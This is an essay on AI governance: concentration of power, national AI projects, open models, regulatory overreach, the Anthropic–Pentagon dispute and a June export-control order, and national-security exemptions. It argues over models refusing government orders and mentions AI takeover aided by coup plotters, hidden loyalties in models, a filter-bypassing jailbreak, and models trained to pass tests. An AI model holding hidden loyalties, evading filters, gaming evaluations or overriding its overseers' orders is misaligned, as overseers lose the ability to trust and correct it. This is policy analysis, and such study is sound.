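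Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, because companies use their newest models before anyone else can. How much this matters depends on how far ahead those models are. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an extreme case in *AGI and World Government*. In this scenario, AI improves itself so quickly that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, decides what happens to the world next. The project might choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to. Forethought calls this speculative and thinks it is more likely if progress is fast and concentrated.

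Slowing development could therefore reduce the risk of a coup as well as the risk of misalignment, but only if the rule doesn't prolong exclusive access to new models. Delaying a model's release while its developer keeps using it prolongs that access, while the AI Futures Project's older-model rule shortens it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that people attempting such a coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because they would have to trust their AI systems with power and couldn't bring in many people to watch those systems without giving the plot away. If so, people who mainly fear misaligned AI have a strong reason to care about coups too.

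### A single national project

How easily anyone could misuse frontier models depends partly on who holds them. One option is for the government to build or take over the strongest models. The best-known early case for this is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that Washington would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. He thought startups couldn't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that something so powerful belonged under a government chain of command, with its legal checks, rather than under a chief executive.

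The United States has not set up such a project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers, to examine how one might succeed or fail. It found severe weaknesses in how the field secures and manages frontier AI. Moving the same people and machines into a government project would not automatically fix them.

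Most proposals in 2026 were about ownership. In June, Trump talked of making the public a partner in AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Asked in October whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly suggested that the leading companies each give up 5% (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

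Two other proposals go much further. Sen. Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would turn the two companies into public laboratories if investors abandoned them. (The second writer is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

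| Proposal | What the government would get | Control over the models |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's reported idea | 5% of each leading company | Little |
| Senator Sanders's bill | 50% of the largest companies' stock | A seven-member commission could use its votes to block decisions |
| Schneier and Sanders | OpenAI and Anthropic, if they fail in the market | Full control, with oversight by Congress |
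| Aschenbrenner's prediction | A national project to build superintelligence | Full control, probably with no comparable American rival |

Public ownership could help slow AI. Senator Sanders wants the public to be able to "slow it down", and his commission could vote against a dangerous training run without waiting for a new law. Schneier and Sanders expect public laboratories to replace competing training runs with research that officials fund according to its public benefit.

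It could also give the government a reason not to slow down. The senator's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. If a long pause halved the companies' value, the same dividend rate would pay people half as much, and they would complain to politicians. Bruce Schneier, who favours nationalising failed companies, made a similar objection to the senator's bill. *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership* (Boulard, 2026) quotes him as saying that the present owners would keep control while the government gained "a conflict of interest" as their regulator.

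People also disagree about which owner is more dangerous. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that shouldn't be left to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major communications technology has prompted similar calls for central control in the name of safety or sharing wealth. Some readers of Schneier and Sanders's essay thought the current administration would use nationalised laboratories for authoritarian control, and one distrusted any government "whoever the top person is". The essay relies on congressional oversight, which would have to be strong enough to restrain a president whose party controlled Congress.

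### Howard's case for open models

Governments could instead try to ensure that nobody has exclusive access. The programmer and AI researcher Jeremy Howard made this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to early proposals for licensing frontier models. He argues that because a general-purpose model, like a computer, can always be used to do harm, a regulator who wants to guarantee safety has to keep people away from the full model and let them use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.

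People inside the company would still have the full model. They could retrain it for any purpose, study how it works and use it to build better ones, so their advantage would grow. Others who wanted power would try to steal the model, bribe someone with access, or get a job at the company or the agency that regulates it. Howard feared that the few groups with access could become more powerful than any state, and that a rule meant to protect society might destroy it. He preferred to publish models openly and regulate harmful uses.

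His argument anticipates the "exclusive access" part of *AI-Enabled Coups* by almost two years, and it applies to governments as well as companies. But the imbalance is smaller than he feared, at least among released models, because the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones. Unreleased models may be further ahead.

Howard also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does no damage until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face makes this much harder to defend, because OpenAI's models did the damage during an internal test. Howard could count testing as use, but then rules about use would have to cover a company's internal testing, which brings them closer to the regulation of development that he opposed.

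People usually object to open release because it arms criminals. Howard answers that most people would use open models to create and protect, and that many defenders with good tools could find and fix threats. His argument is strongest for software, where a defender can repair a flaw before an attacker uses it. It is weaker for biological weapons, because Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage there, and a single success could kill a huge number of people. If an open model turned out to make such attacks easy, nobody could withdraw it.

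Open release can also help repressive governments. Everyone can download the same model, but a government can run far more copies of it than a protester can. The government also doesn't need a supplier's permission, so the agency with 16 H100s could remove the model's refusals and carry out the minister's order without any company knowing. Openness protects people well against someone who has a secret lead, but it gives much less protection against mass surveillance, which existing models can already do, and removes one possible obstacle to it.

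### One project or several

The United States is now closest to having several regulated companies, although the regulation is thin. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this arrangement with merging all Western development into one project. Forethought finds it very unclear which is better, but guesses that one project would be worse because it would concentrate too much power.

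The strongest argument for a single project is that it would reduce competition. Companies rush partly because their rivals do, and a single project would have no Western rival. Forethought thinks this benefit may be modest, because regulation could also restrain several companies, and competition sometimes encourages safety. For example, companies examine one another's models for faults and publish safety research to look responsible.

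Merging the West's AI projects could widen or narrow its lead over China. A single project with all the West's chips might build a longer lead, which would give it time to pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the American model, or even blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Even a longer lead might not produce a slowdown, because politicians would find it hard to pause a project they had created to beat China.

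It is similarly uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would also be a much more valuable target and might attract serious attacks sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies instead.

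The effect on power is clearer. With one project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice a hidden loyalty. Without competitors, the project could keep its best models for itself instead of selling them. It would also probably work more closely with the president than separate companies could, since the president has limited time to deal with each of them. The government could require the project to share access or accept outside checks, but Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project had become very powerful. Companies have a more lasting reason to share access when they need customers.

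Forethought's verdict depends heavily on its estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%. Many people who want to slow AI put the chance much higher. In the AI Futures Project's example, three companies at the monthly risk limit create a total risk of about 40%, while one project at the same monthly rate would create about 16%. The difference could be smaller, because a merged project would have more chips and so might take larger risks each month. Still, someone who believes these numbers could reasonably accept more concentration of power in return for fewer dangerous experiments.

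Having several companies also protects the public less from the government than from any one company, because a government that wants to misuse AI needs only one willing supplier. If each of three companies had an even chance of refusing an improper request, and they decided independently, the government would find at least one willing company 87.5% of the time. During Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, OpenAI made its own deal with the department hours after the government punished Anthropic for its stance, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI's deal may not have covered the uses Anthropic had refused, but it shows how quickly a government can turn to another company. A refusal protects the public only if the other companies refuse too, or if the law forbids the use.

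Companies can also abuse power. Amodei, who runs an AI company, gives the example of the East India Company, which took on many of the functions of a state. He worries that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI, and wants each to check the other. A company that builds surveillance tools for the government and depends on government contracts would be a poor check on it.

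Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It suggests two compromises. In the first, a single project would only pretrain models and test their safety, and it would have to share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would prevent a race to train the largest model, though the project would still hold the strongest one. In the second, several companies would keep competing but would need a central body's approval to train any significantly more capable model. This would restrain the race without merging the companies, but it would also create the kind of licensing board that Howard thought might become the most powerful group in the world, because it could decide who could build the next model.

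## How powers meant for safety can serve political ends

A licensing board with the power to block dangerous models could also block a model because the president disliked the company that made it. Some critics conclude that regulation would increase the danger from states, and that people who fear AI should want less government involvement. Until 2026 they had to argue mostly from the history of other technologies. Since then the US government has twice used broad national security laws against Anthropic, and court documents show much of what officials demanded, threatened and did.

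### Tabarrok's argument

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, accepts that AI companies may be putting the world at risk. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, denies that this is enough reason to involve governments. His argument has four premises:

1. A government consists of thousands of people pursuing their own interests, so it tends to favour small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense.
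2. Politicians care about the next election and their own country, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall later or elsewhere.
3. Governments compete militarily, so they want powerful AI for themselves.
4. Rules for companies won't stop governments from using AI for war, policing and propaganda.

He concludes that government control would probably slow AI overall but speed up its most dangerous uses relative to the rest.

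Tabarrok's evidence for the first two premises includes public debt, fossil fuel subsidies and a 2023 Senate hearing. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman of his statement that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Tabarrok also warns that successful campaigns can backfire. The environmental movement of the 1970s won some of the most powerful regulations ever passed, but he argues that they now hold back solar power, wind farms and high-speed rail, while oil, gas and highways have exemptions. A permit system for AI models could similarly work against its purpose.

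The second premise is too strong as a general rule. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though much of the benefit would come decades later. One reader asked why, if governments ignore such risks, President Biden's commerce secretary had just given Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, a senior post at the government's AI safety institute. The next administration dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name, so the appointment is weak evidence of lasting government interest in AI safety.

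The third and fourth premises are harder to answer. *Misalignment by design*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, builds on a similar worry. It argues that the greatest danger may be a government made more powerful by AI, and would leave fraud, negligence and other harms to ordinary law. But leaving companies alone wouldn't take surveillance tools away from the agencies that already have them. Someone who mainly fears the government's own use of AI needs limits on agencies, whatever the rules for companies.

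### The nuclear comparison

Tabarrok's main historical example is nuclear technology. Governments strictly regulated its civilian use while racing one another to build the most dangerous weapons ever made.

The nuclear example shows that governments can restrict a technology for others while pursuing it themselves. It doesn't show that the restrictions made the weapons race worse. The United States built its first atomic bombs in 1945, about a decade before there was a commercial nuclear industry. By the time American reactor costs rose sharply in the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of warheads. Safety rules also explain only part of the rise in reactor costs.

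Governments also limited the spread of nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. The limits were far from perfect, and American promises to defend allies, among other things, also discouraged countries from building bombs.

The comparison with nuclear technology is weakened by the fact that governments developed the bomb in their own laboratories, whereas the strongest AI models come from companies that sell to everyone. The reader who raised Christiano's appointment also pointed out that if companies do the basic research for commercial reasons, rules that slow them will also slow military AI, even if no official wants that. For instance, a cap on Anthropic's training runs would delay the models it adapts for the armed forces.

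That reply fails if legislators exempt models that companies train for the government. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an American pacing law had a similar exemption, a company could keep training its largest models under a defence contract, and Tabarrok's prediction would come true.

### What the two sides concede

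Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, gave the most popular reply to the LessWrong version of the essay. He complained that supporters of regulation already know how often it misfires, and that they want to try it because they think a world without it is even more likely to end in disaster.

He conceded that he had thought companies would probably capture their regulators, and that this had made him question whether his own work was helping. He therefore didn't want more AI regulation in general. At minimum, he proposed that companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project, and publish their reasons for believing those systems have safe goals. At the other extreme, he suggested a single United Nations project in which countries would vote on each major training run. He also liked a simple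 pause because companies would find it harder to bend than a complicated rule.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued that a desperate situation does not justify a risky remedy. If the pessimists are right, he said, humanity probably loses anyway, so they should take care not to ruin the future in the scenario where they are wrong. He thought that regulation strong enough to reassure the most pessimistic had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies.

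Suppose, as a made-up example, that strict regulation would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe but add ten percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny, and that both are equally bad. The regulation would then do more good than harm only if the chance of catastrophe without it were above 20%, so the decision depends heavily on the starting estimate of risk.

| Chance of AI catastrophe without regulation | Total risk with regulation | Effect |
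|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% + 10% = 50% | 30 points better |
| 20% | 10% + 10% = 20% | No change |
| 10% | 5% + 10% = 15% | 5 points worse |

Two people could agree on everything the regulation would do and still disagree on whether to adopt it. Ngo concluded that people at the two ends of this range were no longer natural allies.

Kokotajlo would dispute the added ten points, because he thinks some regulation would make totalitarianism less likely. The researcher Wei Dai, who wrote that he had arguably lived under a totalitarian government, supports a pause partly to gain time to prevent AI from creating another. Their position is stronger for rules that expose secret projects than for rules that let officials choose who may have a model.

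Another commenter asked why anyone who distrusts short-sighted governments would trust companies that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that owners do think ahead. He argued that a farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the farm's sale price. But that price doesn't reflect damage to the neighbours' land. Similarly, shareholders in an AI company can lose no more than their investment, however many people a disaster kills.

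Tabarrok concedes that private incentives are far from perfect and that competition may push AI forward too quickly, but he wants a reason to believe governments can reliably improve those incentives. Kokotajlo's best answer is to choose rules that are hard to capture.

### Patel's objection to vague terms

In March 2026, soon after the government punished Anthropic for refusing to lift its limits on military use, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay that Anthropic is naive to ask for regulation, because a future authoritarian could use the same regulatory powers against the company. This account of his argument comes from Raydata's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), a set of notes on the essay.

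Patel worries that a leader could redefine terms such as "catastrophic risk", "autonomy risk" and "national security threat". If a model refused a government order because it judged the order wrong, officials could call the refusal an autonomy risk and ban the model. They would then have used a safety rule to remove the kind of model that might obstruct an unlawful order.

The danger depends on how the law is written. Under California's SB 53, for example, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a model evading the control of its developer or user, which is close to the case Patel fears. But an official would also have to argue that the model's refusal could contribute to harm on that scale. The thresholds make a far-fetched claim easier to challenge, although predicting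 the harm still takes judgement.

Robert Wiblin, another podcaster, thinks the question should be how a government gets involved, on what terms and for what purpose, rather than whether it should have more control or less. His view is compatible with Patel's warning, since a later government can use vague terms for a different purpose without changing the law.

Patel has since extended his criticism to rules that hold back releases. Moon FM (2026) lists an episode from December 2 in which he argues that lawmakers should encourage companies to deploy models, partly because the public can't react to models it never sees. This argument resembles Howard's case for openness and is an objection to Amodei's plan to let the government block releases. It applies less to limits on training, because those would keep the companies from having the models as well.

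His evidence that officials would stretch a law is that they did so during the dispute with Anthropic. They threatened to use one law meant to keep companies such as Huawei out of military equipment, and another that Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War.

### The dispute over military use

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of War awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits through the software or directly see how the department used the model.

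In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He didn't say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the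 restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump denounced Anthropic online and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. He wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

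Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the department based its actions on two statutes. Challenges under each statute go to a different court, and the two courts reached opposite results.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
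| First decision | Judge temporarily blocked it on March 26 | Judges declined to pause it in April |
| Final decision | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, by two votes to one, September 25 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. She also found that Hegseth had violated the statute. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum dated after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Officials had claimed that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, but backed away from the claim because the company has no such access. Their remaining argument was that Anthropic had forfeited their "trust", partly through its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

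The government's actions also contradicted its claim that Claude was a threat. Days before making that claim, it had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security. Immediately after that claim, the department kept negotiating with Anthropic and told it, "we are very close here".

The government's underlying argument is reasonable. An army that relies on a model can't easily tell whether the supplier has altered it, and a hidden loyalty of the kind *AI-Enabled Coups* describes would be a grave threat. A cautious department might refuse to depend on a company that objected to some of its plans, and Judge Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, so its argument doesn't explain why it punished only Anthropic.

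The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by the law. When the same court refused to pause the exclusion in April, its judges had weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of managing military procurement during an active conflict, MeriTalk reported.

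The two rulings conflict less than they appear to because they concerned restrictions of different scope. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the surviving restrictions cover the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Judge Lin had struck down a much wider boycott. Anthropic was considering a further appeal, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal the August ruling.

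Still, the September decision gives officials more discretion. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, criticises it for widening what can count as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. The department had acted after Anthropic refused to relax its terms. The decision therefore makes it riskier for companies to check state misuse by refusing such requests, and another supplier may hesitate to insist on similar terms.

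Congress had not written either statute to regulate AI safety. This supports Patel's claim that officials will stretch a broad power, but it also weakens his case against passing an AI law, because the lack of one didn't protect Anthropic. It helped that Anthropic could go to court, obtain the government's records and rely on constitutional rights, but the company still waited almost four weeks for temporary relief under one statute and six months for a final judgment.

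### The order of June 12

In June the administration acted against Anthropic again, this time after a complaint about safety. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on June 9. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend software. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way round the filters, and the government learned of their report.

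On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, restricting access to two of its AI models. According to Bloomberg's account (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026), Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick didn't say why the restrictions were necessary.

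The order let Americans keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the model.

#### Whether the law allowed it

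Lutnick relied on export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter. The letter privately tells the company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. No previous letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

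According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a rule about helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, though his order applied to citizens of every foreign country. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Giving a foreigner a copy of the model's parameters probably would count. But a customer who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the parameters or the code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to foreign remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover it.

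The government could reply that foreign companies can distil any model they can use, so giving them access amounts to gradually transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because export rules don't treat sharing the runnable version of a program with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though engineers can laboriously recover the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework at least plausible, especially for answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

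#### The two accounts of why

The administration published no reasons, so its best-known defence comes from David Sacks, by then its former AI adviser. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner showed users could bypass the barrier between Fable and Mythos's unrestricted abilities. Sacks said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when Amodei refused. He denied any connection with the military dispute. Semafor also reported that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic says officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

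According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), someone had asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and Fable found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from Moonshot, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

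OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This suggests that officials weren't only trying to punish Anthropic, since that would have given them no reason to restrict its competitors. But if they had cared only about the danger, we would expect them to treat models with similar abilities alike, and in mid-June they reportedly had no plans to do so. Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Both motives may have played a part, and Lutnick's letter can't be used to separate them because it gave no explanation.

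#### How it ended

Anthropic negotiated and trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. On June 26, Lutnick let it restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to GovConWire, although no American law requires companies to get a model approved.

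The courts had little chance to intervene. Anthropic's victory in August rested partly on the general law that people use to challenge federal agencies, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from that law. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. A startup called Legion LegalTech sued in late June, as Lawfare reported, but the government lifted the controls about a week later. They had lasted 18 days, less time than Anthropic waited after Trump's February announcement for a court to grant even temporary relief.

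The episode shows that a government can stop a commercial model within hours without giving a public reason. That speed would be valuable in a real emergency, because a model that let amateurs attack power stations could do a lot of damage while lawyers prepared their arguments. But the episode isn't evidence that Washington can slow frontier AI, because the order didn't limit training.

Anthropic had itself asked for the government to have the power to block releases, but it objected that this power should come from a statute and that officials should use it in a way that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise objected that officials had acted without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds, and after people were already using the model.

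### A voluntary framework with secret terms

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a more regular process. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the order directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. This framework is separate from the accord that company leaders signed at the White House in September.

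The framework is voluntary on paper, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have made participation compulsory without a new or existing statute authorizing it, and the order doesn't invoke one.

In practice, a company that declines has to consider what happened to Fable. Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg described as the most significant US intervention yet in an AI company's operations, arrived weeks after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration could have disrupted the offering. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them, computing power for government research, and advance copies of its threat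 reports. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 but said such a process shouldn't become permanent.

This is why several critics call the framework a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that it is one, as its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. Lawfare also described a "de facto" licensing system in October. The label describes the pressure on companies more accurately than it describes the law. A company that "volunteers" to delay a model has no official decision to challenge and no legal standard to cite, and it would have both if officials turned it down under a real licensing statute.

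The government's case for early access is strong. Its experts can look for dangerous hacking abilities before criminals get the model, and 30 days is a short wait. The James Madison Institute points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been giving government testers access to models before release since 2024.

Secrecy is harder to defend. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and was still refusing to release information in November. Officials have a good reason to hide the tests, since a company could train a model to pass them and a hacker could learn from them. But officials could still publish which models the framework covers, what result leads to a delay, and who decides.

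The James Madison Institute predicts that any such choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power". There is no public evidence that officials have used the framework to reward or punish anyone. There probably wouldn't be even if they had, because outsiders don't know the terms and can't check whether two companies received the same treatment. Kokotajlo had wanted companies to report their systems' abilities to the public, partly so that nobody could build one in secret. The framework gives that knowledge to an NSA-led group instead, which adds to the government's advantage over everyone else.

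## Legal and technical limits on government use of AI

A government that regulates AI companies closely may have few rules for its own use of their models. In Europe and the United States, the main AI rules either exempt military and intelligence agencies or let them supervise themselves. Some proposals would close these gaps with new laws. Others would rely on models trained to refuse illegal orders, or on companies to restrict how governments use their products.

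### Exemptions for national security

The EU AI Act bans some of the uses people fear most. Public bodies may not score citizens on their social behaviour, and police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes. National authorities enforce these bans. But Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, exempts AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates it, so a private company that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence service is also exempt.

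Legislators justified the AI Act's national security exemption partly by citing the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to each member state, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis, argues that the exemption conflicts with earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's highest court held that EU privacy law still applied when governments made phone companies hand over customers' data for national security. A future ruling could narrow the exemption.

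According to the same analysis, national security is hard to separate from public security, which the act does cover. Police who use a tool to solve burglaries have to follow the act, while an intelligence service that uses an identical tool against foreign spies doesn't. A counter-terrorism unit could plausibly claim to be doing either kind of work, and its government decides first which one applies. Companies also make the separation harder. Justinas Lingevičius, a researcher quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, notes that some European firms develop military AI and also supply law enforcement.

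The 2026 amendment to the act kept this exemption. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include many police and immigration tools, so for now even the agencies the act covers have few duties beyond obeying its bans.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence. The national security exception is narrower than the EU's, because governments that use it must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. But the treaty has no court of its own, so someone whose government misused AI would have to rely on other law, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets people take European governments to a court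 in Strasbourg.

### American rules for American agencies

US civilian agencies follow M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. They have to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before using it, then monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Each agency decides which of its own tools are high impact, and its chief AI officer can waive the safeguards. The Department of Homeland Security kept its ELITE tool out of the high-impact category by describing it modestly. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

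Trump replaced the rules on military and intelligence agencies' use of AI on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) forbids these agencies to use AI to censor free speech or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little to existing law, since unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. An agency that legally buys millions of people's records and has a model read them all doesn't break the rule.

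The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's more specific guidance, which barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. Tracking peaceful protesters for their opinions would probably still violate the Constitution, but the AI rules no longer contain that ban.

Commanders and agency heads are responsible for enforcing the new memorandum, which gives nobody a right to sue, as is standard for such documents. It ordered that a new policy on how national security agencies govern their AI be produced within 90 days with a classified annex, so some of the limits will be secret. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes the memorandum for paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) doesn't endorse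 that criticism, but describes a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

Congress could set more lasting limits, because a president can't revoke a statute without it. It would usually do this through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. Many speed up adoption, but others require the Pentagon to write standards for its use of AI and set up a steering committee of senior officials.

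### Human judgement over weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is an internal Department of Defense policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. It doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain weapons before the department develops or fields them.

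Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is also unclear. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. An officer might send a drone swarm after a particular formation of tanks, which scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether the officer selected those targets.

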